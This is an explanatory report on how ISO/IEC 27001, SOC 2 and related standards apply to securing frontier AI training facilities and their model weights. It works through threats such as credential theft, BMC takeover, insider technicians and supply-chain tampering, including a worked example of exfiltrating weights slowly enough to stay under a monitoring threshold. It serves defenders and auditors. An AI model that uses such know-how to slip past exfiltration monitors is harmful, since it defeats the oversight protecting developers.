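# Data centre security standards and AI training facilities: ISO/IEC 27001 and beyond

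## What a training facility holds and how security standards work

Data centre security standards set out how an organisation should protect a building full of computers and the information on them. The best known is ISO/IEC 27001, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Banks, hospitals and cloud companies follow it, and their customers often ask for proof. It is meant for organisations of every kind, most of which hold ordinary business data such as payrolls, contracts and customer records.

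A facility that trains frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, holds something else. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a US think tank's survey of the common standards, the expected attackers include highly capable states and sophisticated insiders, and the expected attacks include sabotage of a training run as well as theft. The survey's main finding is that nobody designed the common standards for AI training, although they have proved effective in the traditional data centres and business networks for which their authors wrote them. (A control is a single safeguard, such as logging entry to a server room.)

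### Weights and checkpoints

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, Thiergart (2025) describes weights as massive matrices stored mostly in data centres, though researchers sometimes keep them on laptops. A thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release, as Thiergart points out, so the developer loses both its investment and control over how others use the model.

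A model's weights exist in many copies because machines break. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's Llama 3, whose training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Without saved copies, a serious failure could force the run to start over. To prevent this, the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and everything else needed to resume the run.

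In the common arrangement that Han and colleagues describe, a full snapshot is seven times the size of the working weights. The working copy of the weights takes two bytes per parameter (a parameter is one of the model's numbers). The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, adds a more precise master copy and two running statistics for each parameter. These take another twelve bytes, bringing the total to fourteen bytes per parameter.

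*FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) reports that one run at the data company Snowflake produced two kinds of checkpoint, one with 923 gigabytes of state for resuming training and the other with about 225 gigabytes of weights for running the model. A thief would need only the smaller checkpoint to use the model, but with the larger one could also continue training it from where the developer left off.

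A checkpoint can also be moved off the cluster that wrote it. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes training software that labels each saved piece by its place in the whole model, so that a run can resume on machines in a different arrangement. Engineers have good reasons to want this flexibility, but it would also help someone who stole a checkpoint.

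### Where the copies sit during training

The live weights sit in accelerator memory, which is fast memory packaged with the AI chip. One chip cannot hold a frontier model and its training state, so software spreads them over many. The chips must exchange results at every step over the accelerator fabric, a very fast internal network. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, gives NVLink as an example of a link within a rack and InfiniBand as an example of one between racks. The fabric relies on remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without going through the operating system.

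After every training step, the system Yao and He describe sends about 260 gigabytes of weights to the machines that run the model, over a network that carries about 390 gigabytes a second from one machine to another. In an ordinary office network, security staff can put a firewall or inspection device in the path of traffic. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that accelerator fabrics have no such points, and that common monitoring techniques may be infeasible at these volumes. An intruder on the fabric is therefore hard to detect with the usual tools.

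Checkpoints are stored in more places than the live weights. Han and colleagues' design keeps some recovery data in the machine's own memory, some in a neighbouring machine's memory and some in remote storage, because a software crash, a machine failure and a rack-wide power cut each destroy different copies. It is a research system tested on 16 accelerators, but the same reasoning applies to large clusters. The more kinds of failure the developer wants to survive, the more places hold a copy. Yao and He used a simpler method and wrote full checkpoints to the training machine's own disk. Each save took about 70 seconds, and they accepted that they would lose the checkpoint if someone replaced the machine. Besides local disks, a facility usually has shared file systems and large object stores, and the developer may keep backups at another site.

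### The management plane

Administrators of a large cluster start, configure and update its servers remotely through the management plane, which includes job schedulers, the software that configures the fabric, and the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small controller on each server's board. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) describes BMCs as trusted components that work separately from the operating system and allow remote control even when the server is shut down. According to Guo and Tomlinson, a BMC can change a server's start-up settings, install firmware (the low-level software built into hardware) and control how the machine boots.

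An intruder with that access operates below the level of most security software, and reinstalling the operating system may not remove them. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and nine working exploits, and warns that one compromised controller can give lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet. Neal Ziring, a technical director at the US NSA, has called protection of these controllers "frequently overlooked". The Foundation for American Innovation recommends that facilities treat the management plane as "Tier-0", security staff's label for systems whose loss means losing everything else.

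### Who controls what, and an example facility

The developer owns the model, and the operator runs the building or the machines. They are often separate companies, and much depends on what the developer rents.

A developer that rents space brings its own servers. The operator supplies the building, guards, power and cooling, and its staff have physical access to the machines but no accounts on them. A developer that rents machines gives up far more control, because the operator then runs the BMCs and much of the rest of the management plane. Sharing hardware between customers creates new ways for data to leak. For example, Guo and Tomlinson note that an accelerator may expose one customer's data to the next if its memory isn't properly cleared. They describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which the model's owner fears for the weights, the users fear for their data and the operator fears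 malicious code from either. Confidential computing partly addresses this by using hardware that keeps data in use encrypted and isolated from the host machine and its operator.

A fixed example makes the standards easier to compare. Suppose that one developer leases a whole building from an operator and fills it with tens of thousands of its own accelerators. The operator looks after the site, the power and the cooling. The developer runs the machines, the fabric and the management plane, and shares them with no other customer. It is training a model of one trillion parameters and stores each parameter in two bytes:

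1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

These illustrative figures don't describe an actual site, but they are plausible because Tao and colleagues ran training configurations of up to 1.2 trillion parameters on just 512 accelerators.

Two terabytes fits on one portable drive. At the speed Yao and He measured, it would pass from one machine to another in about five seconds. An internet connection of ten gigabits a second, which is modest for a data centre, would carry it out in under half an hour. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that rate, the same theft would take almost two days, which gives the defenders some time to notice. A full training snapshot, at fourteen bytes per parameter, comes to 14 terabytes.

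Running the model also takes far less equipment than training it, so a thief does not need a training facility. The accelerators that Yao and He used each have about 190 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight accelerators each could hold the example weights with room to spare.

### Three aims, and the attacks on each

Security standards commonly group their aims under confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards*, from TIA, the industry association behind a well-known building standard, uses the same three. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the system without permission. Availability means that both are usable when their owner needs them.

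Theft of the weights or the training methods breaches confidentiality. Thiergart considers theft of the methods harder to prevent, because a valuable secret may be a couple of lines of code, too small for any limit on outgoing traffic to catch.

Attacks on integrity include poisoning training data, altering checkpoints and tampering with the training run. Thiergart warns that even covert sabotage, whose effects may be gradual at first, can use up a developer's resources and set it back substantially. Such attacks are hard to detect partly because hardware faults also cause errors. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns a wrong result without raising an alarm, so an odd number in a checkpoint could come from an accident or an attack. They also cite research in which attackers badly reduced a model's accuracy by disturbing the memory of graphics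 chips.

An attacker compromises availability by cutting the power, disabling the cooling or deleting the checkpoints. Such an attack on the example facility would expose no secrets, but it would leave tens of thousands of accelerators idle.

The aims conflict. Every extra backup protects availability but gives a thief another target. When the developer suspects an intruder, shutting down the cluster protects the weights but halts the training run. The Foundation for American Innovation lists the cost of the lost computing time among the factors that complicate this decision.

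### Four kinds of standard

Four kinds of security document could apply to the room where the example facility keeps its checkpoints. A management standard covers how an organisation runs its security, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks, and how they choose and check controls. A building standard covers the physical site. A control catalogue is a long list of safeguards from which an organisation selects. An overlay adapts a catalogue to a particular use by adding to it and changing it.

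| Kind | Examples and authors | Bearing on the checkpoint store |
|---|---|---|
| Management standard | ISO/IEC 27001 (the two international bodies) | The developer assesses the risk to checkpoints, picks controls and reviews them |
| Building standard | TIA-942 (US-based Telecommunications Industry Association); EN 50600 (European standards bodies); ISO/IEC 22237 (the two international bodies) | The operator provides barriers, power and cooling of a stated grade |
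| Control catalogue | SP 800-53 (NIST) | The developer selects specific safeguards, such as encryption of stored data |
| Overlay | SP 800-234, for supercomputers (NIST, with laboratories and industry) | The developer adjusts those safeguards to a cluster built for speed |

An organisation can combine them, and a company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate may well draw its controls from the NIST catalogue. None of the documents in the table is specific to AI. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that established standards and guidelines for AI data centre security are still lacking, and the Foundation for American Innovation proposes to fill the gap with overlays on SP 800-53, starting from its controls for high-impact systems. The advantage of overlays is that they build on a proven catalogue. However, an overlay can require a safeguard on the accelerator fabric, but somebody still has to invent one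 that works there.

### Declarations, audit reports and certificates

Outsiders rarely get to inspect a data centre, so they rely on what the organisation or an auditor says about its security. In a self-declaration, the organisation states that it follows a standard, and no outsider has to check. An audit report gives an independent accountant's opinion after examining the organisation, along with the evidence. Certification is more formal, with an auditing company stating that the organisation meets a standard within a stated scope. If the certification is accredited, a separate body has checked that the auditing company is competent to certify.

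SOC 2 is the common audit report among technology companies. The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, introduced it in 2011, according to arc42's *SOC 2*. The audit produces a report and an opinion, not a certificate, although companies often advertise one. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the auditor uses criteria in five areas: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a period, and includes the auditor's tests and their results. Only parties with enough knowledge of the system may use the report, so the public seldom sees one.

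Three features limit what such a report could prove about the example facility. SOC 2 applies to a system that provides a service, so a developer's report on its chatbot need not cover the cluster on which it trained the model. The auditor also judges whether the company met its own commitments and requirements, so a developer that has promised its customers nothing about weights could receive a clean opinion without any test of how it protects them. Finally, because the developer leases the building, its report may either include the operator's controls (the inclusive method) or leave them out (the carve-out method). A carve-out report contains almost nothing about the guards, the doors or the power supply.

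The auditor's care also matters. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for both SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 and steering customers to auditors who approved it without reading it. Delve denies this, saying that it supplied standard templates and that independent auditors are responsible for the audit opinions. The allegations remain in dispute, and Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, assumes that such practices are not the norm. It advises customers to ask what the report leaves out, when the testing took place and how independent the auditor was.

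The AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It also warns, in the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, that some firms rely too heavily on outside software, which can produce identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for quite different clients. It now tells the accountants who review other firms' work that one SOC 2 file is often not enough to judge a firm by. If they see warning signs, they may compare about five files from different partners.

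## ISO/IEC 27001 and its family: what is required and what a certificate proves

An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor, unlike a SOC 2 auditor, certifies an information security management system (ISMS), which is the set of policies, roles, records and routines through which an organisation runs its security.

The current text is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the third edition, which replaced the 2013 one. It is 19 pages long (IEC, 2022). An organisation that claims to conform must meet every requirement in Clauses 4 to 10. It may leave out any of the 93 controls listed in Annex A if it can justify the omission. Two certified companies therefore follow the same process but may have quite different safeguards.

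### From the scope to the Statement of Applicability

The organisation first sets the scope, meaning the part of its activity the ISMS covers (clause 4.3). It must consider its own circumstances, the requirements of customers, regulators and other interested parties, and the points where its work depends on other organisations. It must then write the boundary down. In the example facility, the developer could draw the boundary around the whole company, the training facility and the staff who run it, or only the chatbot it sells. The standard sets no minimum scope. If the developer includes the facility, it must also take account of the operator.

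Top management then adopts a security policy, provides money and people, and assigns responsibility for the system (clause 5). As a result, someone senior has to answer for the decisions that follow.

The organisation then assesses its risks (clause 6.1.2). It sets criteria, including how much risk it will accept. It identifies what could damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information in scope, and names an owner for each risk. It estimates each risk's consequences and "realistic likelihood", uses both to determine the level of risk, and compares that level with its criteria. Repeated assessments must produce consistent and comparable results.

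The standard prescribes no scale for any of this. Suppose that the developer scores consequence and likelihood from 1 to 5, multiplies them, and accepts any risk that scores 8 or less. It gives the theft of a full checkpoint by a foreign intelligence service a consequence of 5. The outcome then depends on the likelihood:

Likelihood 1: 5 × 1 = 5, so the developer may accept the risk

Likelihood 3: 5 × 3 = 15, so the developer must treat it

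These figures are invented, but many organisations use a similar method. An auditor can ask the developer to explain its score, and can object if it scored similar risks differently. However, the auditor has no official figure for how likely a state is to succeed in stealing from an AI company, so a developer that rates this risk low could pass, as could one that rates it high.

The organisation chooses a treatment for each risk it will not accept as it stands (clause 6.1.3). The usual options are to reduce the risk with controls, avoid it by giving up the activity, or share it with another party, such as an insurer. The organisation then determines all the controls the treatment requires. It may take them from any source or design its own, so the developer could take a limit on outgoing traffic from the NIST catalogue or have its engineers design one.

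The organisation turns to Annex A only after this, to check that it has not overlooked a necessary control. ISO/IEC notes that the annex is not exhaustive, so an organisation that starts by ticking off its 93 controls may miss safeguards that its own risks call for. None of the controls mentions an accelerator fabric, for example, so the developer would have to identify that risk itself.

The Statement of Applicability records the result. It contains:

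- the controls that the organisation considers necessary
- the reason for including each one
- whether the organisation has implemented it
- the reason for excluding any control in Annex A

In its statement of applicability, the developer might include control 8.24, on cryptography, because a thief could copy stored checkpoints, and mark it as implemented. It might exclude 8.30, on outsourced development, because it writes all its own software. The implementation entry matters because a control can be necessary but still unfinished.

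The organisation also writes a treatment plan, and each risk owner must approve it and accept the remaining risk. If the example developer follows the standard, a particular manager has accepted the remaining risk that someone steals the weights.

### Keeping the system running

The organisation carries out its plan and repeats the risk assessment at planned intervals, or when significant changes are proposed or occur (clause 8). A much more capable model would be a good reason to reassess, because its weights would be worth more to a thief. Under the standard, the organisation decides whether the change is significant.

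The organisation also conducts internal audits at planned intervals (clause 9.2). The auditors check whether the ISMS meets the organisation's own requirements and those of the standard, and whether it works in practice. They must be objective and impartial, so the engineer who runs the checkpoint store should not audit it.

Top management then reviews the system (clause 9.3). It looks at the audit results, the state of the treatment plan, external changes and the results of its earlier decisions, and decides what to improve. If anyone finds a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, the organisation has to correct it and consider the cause (clause 10.2). Suppose an auditor discovers that an engineer who left in March still has an account on the checkpoint store. The developer must delete the account, find out why nobody closed it and check whether other former staff still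 have access.

### The 93 controls

Annex A sorts its controls into four themes. The numbering starts at 5 because it follows the chapters of ISO/IEC 27002, the companion standard the controls come from.

| Theme | Numbers | Count | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 5.1 to 5.37 | 37 | Threat intelligence; security terms in supplier contracts |
| People | 6.1 to 6.8 | 8 | Background checks; remote working |
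| Physical | 7.1 to 7.14 | 14 | Perimeters; secure disposal of equipment |
| Technological | 8.1 to 8.34 | 34 | Privileged access; logging; data leakage prevention |

Most controls are a single sentence, usually a general one. Control 8.12, for example, requires data leakage prevention on systems that handle sensitive information, but doesn't specify a technique or a limit on how much data may leave. Control 6.1 is more specific than most, requiring background checks before people join the organisation and again while they work there, in proportion to the sensitivity of the information and the perceived risk.

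The physical controls matter most to whoever runs the building:

| Control | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|
| 7.1 Physical security perimeters | Define perimeters and use them to protect areas that contain information and related assets |
| 7.2 Physical entry | Protect secure areas with suitable entry controls and access points |
| 7.3 Securing offices, rooms and facilities | Design physical security for these spaces and put it in place |
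| 7.4 Physical security monitoring | Monitor the premises continuously for unauthorised access |
| 7.5 Physical and environmental threats | Protect infrastructure against natural disasters and other physical threats, deliberate or accidental |
| 7.6 Working in secure areas | Design security measures for work inside secure areas and apply them |
| 7.7 Clear desk and clear screen | Set and enforce rules for papers, removable media and screens |
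| 7.8 Equipment siting and protection | Put equipment in a secure place and protect it |
| 7.9 Assets off-premises | Protect assets that are away from the site |
| 7.10 Storage media | Manage media from purchase through use and transport to disposal, in line with the classification scheme |
| 7.11 Supporting utilities | Protect computing facilities from power cuts and other utility failures |
| 7.12 Cabling security | Protect power and data cables from interception, interference and damage |
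| 7.13 Equipment maintenance | Maintain equipment correctly, so that information stays available, intact and confidential |
| 7.14 Secure disposal or re-use | Before disposal or re-use, check that storage media no longer hold sensitive data or licensed software |

The list sets no numerical requirements. An organisation can meet control 7.4 with guards, cameras or alarms, and control 7.11 does not specify how long backup power must last. Building standards such as ISO/IEC 22237 cover those details.

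In the example facility, the operator would do most of the work under controls 7.1 to 7.5 and 7.11. The developer owns the disks, so it is mainly responsible for 7.10 and 7.14. If the facility is in scope, the developer must still account for the perimeter, even though another company built it. Controls 5.19 to 5.22 require the developer to agree security terms with its suppliers and monitor their performance.

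Some guides still use the numbering of the 2013 edition, which had 114 controls in 14 groups and put physical security in group A.11. The old A.11.1.1, on perimeters, corresponds to today's 7.1, and A.11.2.3, on cabling, to 7.12. Mixing the editions causes confusion because A.7, which now covers physical security, used to cover staff. An old A.11 checklist also lacks a separate control for physical security monitoring, which ISO/IEC added in 2022 as 7.4.

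### How certification works

To obtain a certificate, an organisation hires a certification body, which must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 when it does accredited work. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses EY CertifyPoint. According to AWS's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022*, the Dutch Accreditation Council accredits EY CertifyPoint, and countries with a member in the International Accreditation Forum recognise the company's certificates.

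The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors mostly review documents, including the scope, the risk assessment, the Statement of Applicability and the plans for internal audit and management review, to judge whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch them work, visit sites and examine records to test whether staff do what the documents describe. The organisation must correct any major nonconformity before it receives a certificate, but an acceptable plan to correct a minor one may be enough.

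Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year, as Salesforce's *ISO 27001* explains. A fuller recertification audit then starts the next cycle. For example, the IBM Cloud certificate from Bureau Veritas (2026) lists a previous cycle due to end on 1 October 2026, a recertification audit in August, and a new expiry date of 1 October 2029. A certificate can lapse or change before it expires, so a customer should check its status. Schellman, another certification body, keeps a directory where customers can do this.

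Auditors check samples, since no team could inspect every door and account. At the example facility, they might pick some visitor records, some recent cluster changes and a few dozen user accounts, and ask who approved each one. When a company has many similar sites, they may visit only some in a given year. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* for the network company Lumen, issued in September 2026, lists about 90 locations.

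A sample can show whether a routine generally works, but it is a poor way to find a rare failure. Suppose that 5 of the developer's 1,000 accounts should no longer exist, and that an intruder could use any one of them. An auditor who picks 25 accounts at random has only about a 12 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five.

### What the certificate attests to

AWS describes its certificate as covering its "security management process over a specified scope of services and data centers". Such a certificate means that an auditor has confirmed that the organisation has a working system for managing risk within a scope the organisation set itself.

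Certification bodies limit what their certificates claim. The Lumen certificate states that the audits "are not designed to detect or prevent criminal activity" and that readers should not treat certification as a guarantee against breaches. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2024) for AWS, under a Singaporean cloud standard, cites the limits of sampling and disclaims any assurance about the company's performance.

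In stage 2 and surveillance audits, auditors examine controls in use, but they judge them against the organisation's own aims, as in a SOC 2 report. Entry checks that aim only to stop opportunistic thieves can therefore count as effective. Companies tend to describe the audits more generously. Microsoft, with some justification, presents its yearly audit of Azure, its cloud platform, as independent validation that security controls "are in place and operating effectively".

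Clauses 4 to 10 do not specify what kind of attacker the organisation must withstand. The standard does not require a test attack of a given strength, and the certificate carries no grade. ISO/IEC describes the standard as a way to assess whether an organisation can meet its "own information security requirements", so a developer that plans for ordinary criminals may hold the same certificate as one that plans for hostile states.

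The certificate still shows a customer that outside auditors have looked for named risk owners, reasons for omitted controls and a record of corrected mistakes, and that they intend to return within a year. A company without such habits would probably struggle to run more demanding defences. Anyone concerned about the model weights also needs to read the scope, which shows whether the certificate covers the training facility, and the Statement of Applicability, which shows whether the developer has implemented data leakage prevention there. Even together, these documents do not show whether two terabytes of data could leave the building in half an hour.

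### Related standards

ISO and IEC publish a whole family of documents around ISO/IEC 27001, most of which give guidance.

Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 states each control in a sentence or so, and ISO/IEC 27002 explains the control's purpose and how to carry it out. IT Governance's *ISO/IEC 27002:2022* describes the standard as support for an ISMS based on 27001. ISO/IEC 27005 gives guidance on managing information security risks, and would help the example developer choose a sensible scoring method. Neither standard specifies how much risk the developer should accept.

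ISO/IEC 27017 applies the controls to cloud computing. ITPro's *Microsoft awarded ISO 27017 cloud security certification* quotes a Microsoft director who said it gives guidance on 37 existing controls and seven new ones. The standard is useful when a developer rents machines, because the provider and customer then have to agree on who is responsible for what. Companies often list it with ISO/IEC 27018 for public clouds and ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy management, but those two standards protect personal data and have little bearing on model weights.

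ISO/IEC 27036 has several parts and covers security in supplier relationships. It expands on controls 5.19 to 5.22. The developer could use it to decide what to demand of the building's operator or of the companies that supply its servers.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, so an organisation can be certified against it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes the standard's aim as the responsible, ethical and effective use of AI. When Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate, it listed policies for ethical and secure development, testing, transparency and clear responsibilities. These include security, but a company could manage its AI responsibly in most respects and still store its model checkpoints insecurely. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore weak evidence that a company's models are protected against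 theft.

ISO/IEC 27090 is closer to the subject, since it deals with security threats specific to AI systems. ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October 2026, though older pages describe it as a draft. Work began in 2022, according to ISO27001security's commentary *AI security standard 27090*. The standard covers the consequences of these threats throughout a system's life, and ways to detect and mitigate them. It applies to organisations of any size that develop or use AI. Its stated aim is to provide information, so it can improve a developer's risk assessment but does not set requirements that an auditor could certify against.

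### Which certificates AI companies hold

OpenAI's *Trust Portal* announces an ISO/IEC 27001:2022 certificate for three services: the API (through which other companies' software uses its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. It adds that the controls conform to 27017 and 27018, and that the system extends to 27701. A newer list, *Product compliance status* (2026), also includes the coding assistant Codex and versions of ChatGPT for teachers and healthcare. These are all products that customers use, and neither source lists a training cluster.

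The company's ISO/IEC 42001 system has a wider scope. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes it as covering consumer and business "products and models", with OpenAI as both producer and provider. This wording comes closer to covering training, but it concerns how AI is managed and mentions no facility.

Anthropic lists ISO 27001:2022 and ISO/IEC 42001:2023 on a help page about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API. The page mentions no sites or clusters, and refers readers to the company's trust portal for the documents themselves. An outsider cannot use either company's public statements as evidence that its training clusters are secure, but the statements also don't show that the clusters are badly protected or that no auditor has seen them.

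Cloud companies publish more about the locations their certificates cover. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024) for Microsoft lists Azure's data centres by region and city. It also names the services covered, including Azure Machine Learning, the Azure OpenAI Service and Azure Singularity, Microsoft's system for scheduling AI training and other AI work. This comes closer to describing training infrastructure than OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements do, but it does not identify a particular cluster or any developer's training run. The printed expiry date was June 2026, so the document shows how Microsoft words its scope but cannot prove what certification the company holds today.

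Google's certificate from EY CertifyPoint (2024) covers only enterprise customers and "selected production infrastructure" at listed data centres. The word "selected" leaves open which machines at those sites are excluded. Google Cloud separately lists the services in scope, which in August 2025 included generative AI on Vertex AI, its platform for building and running models.

AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified* claims certification to 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701, and lists the services in scope. Parulekar, a compliance manager at AWS, reports that one recertification added a new region, Taipei, and one new service to that scope. A new training site would also have to be added before a certificate covered it. AWS tells customers that using its cloud does not certify them "by association", though it may make their own certification easier.

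CoreWeave rents AI computing to other companies, as a cloud operator does, and occupies some buildings owned by others, like the developer in the example. It displays badges for 27001, 27017 and 27018 and supplies detailed documents on request. It also requires its landlords to adhere to SOC 2 and ISO 27001 throughout their contracts. This is a sensible use of the supplier controls, though adhering to a standard is a weaker condition than holding a certificate for the building.

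The example developer could impose the same condition on its operator and still have a checkpoint store that neither company's certificate covers, even though both certificates are valid. The operator's certificate might cover the building and the services it provides there, as Lumen's does for its rented data centre space, while the developer's might cover only its chatbot.

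## ISO/IEC 27001 controls applied to a training cluster

Suppose the example developer includes the whole training facility in the scope of its certificate and takes hostile states seriously in its risk assessment. It must then choose controls for each attack it expects. Six threats cover a wide range: stolen credentials, a takeover of the management plane, a technician with access to the servers, altered hardware or firmware, leaking signals, and tampering with checkpoints or training data.

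ISO/IEC 27002, the guidance on the Annex A controls, is advisory and uses "should" instead of "shall", so an auditor cannot fail the developer merely for departing from it. The developer still has to show that its own arrangements work. FacilitiesNet's *How Certifications Can Help Protect Data Centers* gives the example of security guards, for whom an organisation has to demonstrate how often it trains them, how it reviews incidents and how it corrects failures.

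### A researcher's stolen credentials

Annex A is at its strongest against an attacker who logs in as a researcher and tries to copy a checkpoint, which is much the same attack that ordinary businesses face. Under control 8.5, on secure authentication, ISO/IEC recommends a second proof of identity for critical systems and suggests a further check when somebody logs in from an unusual place or device. Control 8.2 restricts privileged access, meaning the rights of administrators and others who can override normal limits. The developer can grant these rights for a single task and let them expire. Control 8.3 governs who may read, change or delete information. For the most valuable information, the guidance includes optional rules that limit access to certain times, prevent copying and raise an alert on misuse.

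An auditor would ask for the list of people who can read checkpoints, the record of its last review and the login settings. The auditor might also pick a few data exports and ask who approved them, because the guidance on data leakage prevention (8.12) says the data's owner should make that decision. Logs are the other main evidence. Under control 8.15, users should not be able to delete records of their own activity, and an auditor can test this by asking an administrator to try.

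These controls make the theft harder, but the researcher may have good reason to read checkpoints every day. For monitoring (8.16), ISO/IEC advises organisations to establish a baseline of each user's normal behaviour and look for departures from it. An intruder who keeps to the researcher's habits may never trigger an alarm. Suppose that the system reacts when one account sends more than 50 gigabytes a day out of the facility, and the intruder sends 40:

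2,000 gigabytes ÷ 40 gigabytes a day = 50 days

The thief would have the weights in under two months, even though the auditor would find a documented threshold and a working alarm. A lower threshold would slow the thief but cause more false alarms. The developer could instead forbid researchers from exporting any weights, which the standard allows but does not require.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends quorum-based access in its *Foundational Security Practices*. Two or more administrators must cooperate to carry out a security-critical task, so one stolen login isn't enough. This is a stronger safeguard than ISO/IEC's guidance on privileged access, which includes an approval process but does not call for two people to act together.

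The stolen account may also belong to software. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI agents as insiders, alongside employees and contractors. Control 8.2 also covers software components and services, so the developer can put an agent's account under the same rules as a person's. But a baseline of usual working hours is of little use for an agent that works around the clock.

### A takeover of the management plane

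ISO/IEC wrote the relevant controls for computer administration in general, but most of them suit a training cluster. Under control 8.20, the developer should keep administration channels separate from other traffic, authenticate the systems that join the network, and be able to cut off critical parts of the network during an attack. Under 8.9, the developer should change default passwords, disable functions it doesn't need, and compare each machine's settings with an approved template. Control 8.18 restricts utility programs that can override other safeguards, and a tool that installs firmware on thousands of servers at once is an obvious candidate.

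The evidence would include network diagrams, lists of administrators, reports of settings that differ from the template, and the results of a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in with the developer's permission. An auditor could also ask the developer to demonstrate that an ordinary office laptop cannot reach a server's BMC.

Updates are harder, because installing new firmware may mean restarting a server, and a large training run can last weeks or months. ISO/IEC allows an organisation to delay an update until an operation has finished, and suggests tighter access restrictions or closer monitoring when the organisation cannot install one. The developer could therefore leave a known flaw in its controllers for the rest of the run and still satisfy the auditor, if it had assessed the risk and recorded its reasons.

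The evidence may also be unreliable. An inventory tool typically reads the firmware version from the controller, and a compromised controller can report a false version. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware root of trust, an unchangeable component that verifies software before it runs, but Annex A does not mention one. The guidance on malware (8.7) warns that an organisation may have to rewrite infected firmware, which at the example facility could mean rewriting it on thousands of servers.

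### A technician with access to the servers

According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in very large clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly. Technicians are therefore in the server halls all the time, and broken parts regularly leave the building. The technicians may work for the developer, the operator or the server manufacturer.

Several physical controls address this threat. ISO/IEC advises organisations to admit suppliers' staff only when necessary, monitor them, and inspect people's belongings on the way in and out (control 7.2). Organisations should also avoid unsupervised work in secure areas and ban unauthorised cameras (7.6). Only authorised people should carry out repairs, and someone should check a machine for tampering before it goes back into service (7.13). Control 6.1 adds background checks. The developer has to write screening terms for the operator's technicians into the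 contract, as far as local law permits.

Before equipment goes back to its maker, ISO/IEC also suggests removing the disks and memory (8.10). This works for an ordinary server, but a technician cannot simply take out an accelerator's built-in memory. That memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so the disks are the greater concern. If a training machine writes checkpoints to its own disk, as Yao and He's did, a failed disk may hold part of the model. Encrypting the whole disk protects this data as long as the developer uses a strong key and never stores it on the same disk.

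An auditor can test these routines fairly well. For example, the auditor can choose ten failed disks from the inventory and ask for proof of their destruction, or compare the entry log with the repair tickets and look for visits that have no matching ticket.

Supervision of technicians is weaker than it appears, because the supervisor must understand the work well enough to notice something wrong, and the two may conspire. Bag searches don't help against a technician who wants to damage the training run, because doing so doesn't require carrying anything out of the building. Confidential computing would limit what a technician could read from a running machine, but Annex A does not require it.

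### Altered hardware or firmware from a supplier

A state could alter a component before the developer receives it. Control 5.21 covers the technology supply chain. In its guidance, ISO/IEC advises organisations to trace critical components to their origin and check that they are genuine, for example with anti-tamper labels and digital signatures. A digital signature lets the buyer verify that firmware is exactly what the supplier released. ISO/IEC also advises organisations to seek assurance that a product has no unexpected features, and to treat performance outside the specification as a possible sign of tampering.

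As evidence, the developer could produce contracts, supplier reviews, delivery inspections and records of signature checks. None of these would reveal that an intruder had already broken into a supplier's systems and altered its firmware, because the supplier would unknowingly sign the altered version. ISO/IEC acknowledges that an organisation generally cannot inspect its vendors' quality control, and advises it to rely on their reputation instead. That is reasonable for a company buying office computers, but the vendor that a foreign intelligence service most wants to exploit may have an excellent reputation.

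The developer also cannot find the problem by taking machines apart. A cluster of 40,000 accelerators, with eight in each server, would have 5,000 servers. If an attacker had altered one server, dismantling 50 at random would give a 1 per cent chance of picking the altered one, and the inspector would still have to recognise the change.

Software raises similar problems. Guo and Tomlinson cite a 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, in which an attacker planted a malicious package among its dependencies. Control 8.19 covers software installation, and ISO/IEC advises organisations to monitor externally supplied packages for unauthorised changes. Developers can at least inspect open-source code, which they can rarely do with an accelerator's firmware.

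Some of the remaining risk is beyond any single company's control. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the US think tank IAPS, warns that AI data centres depend on some components manufactured in China. It urges governments to map these dependencies and move production to more trusted locations.

### Leaking emanations

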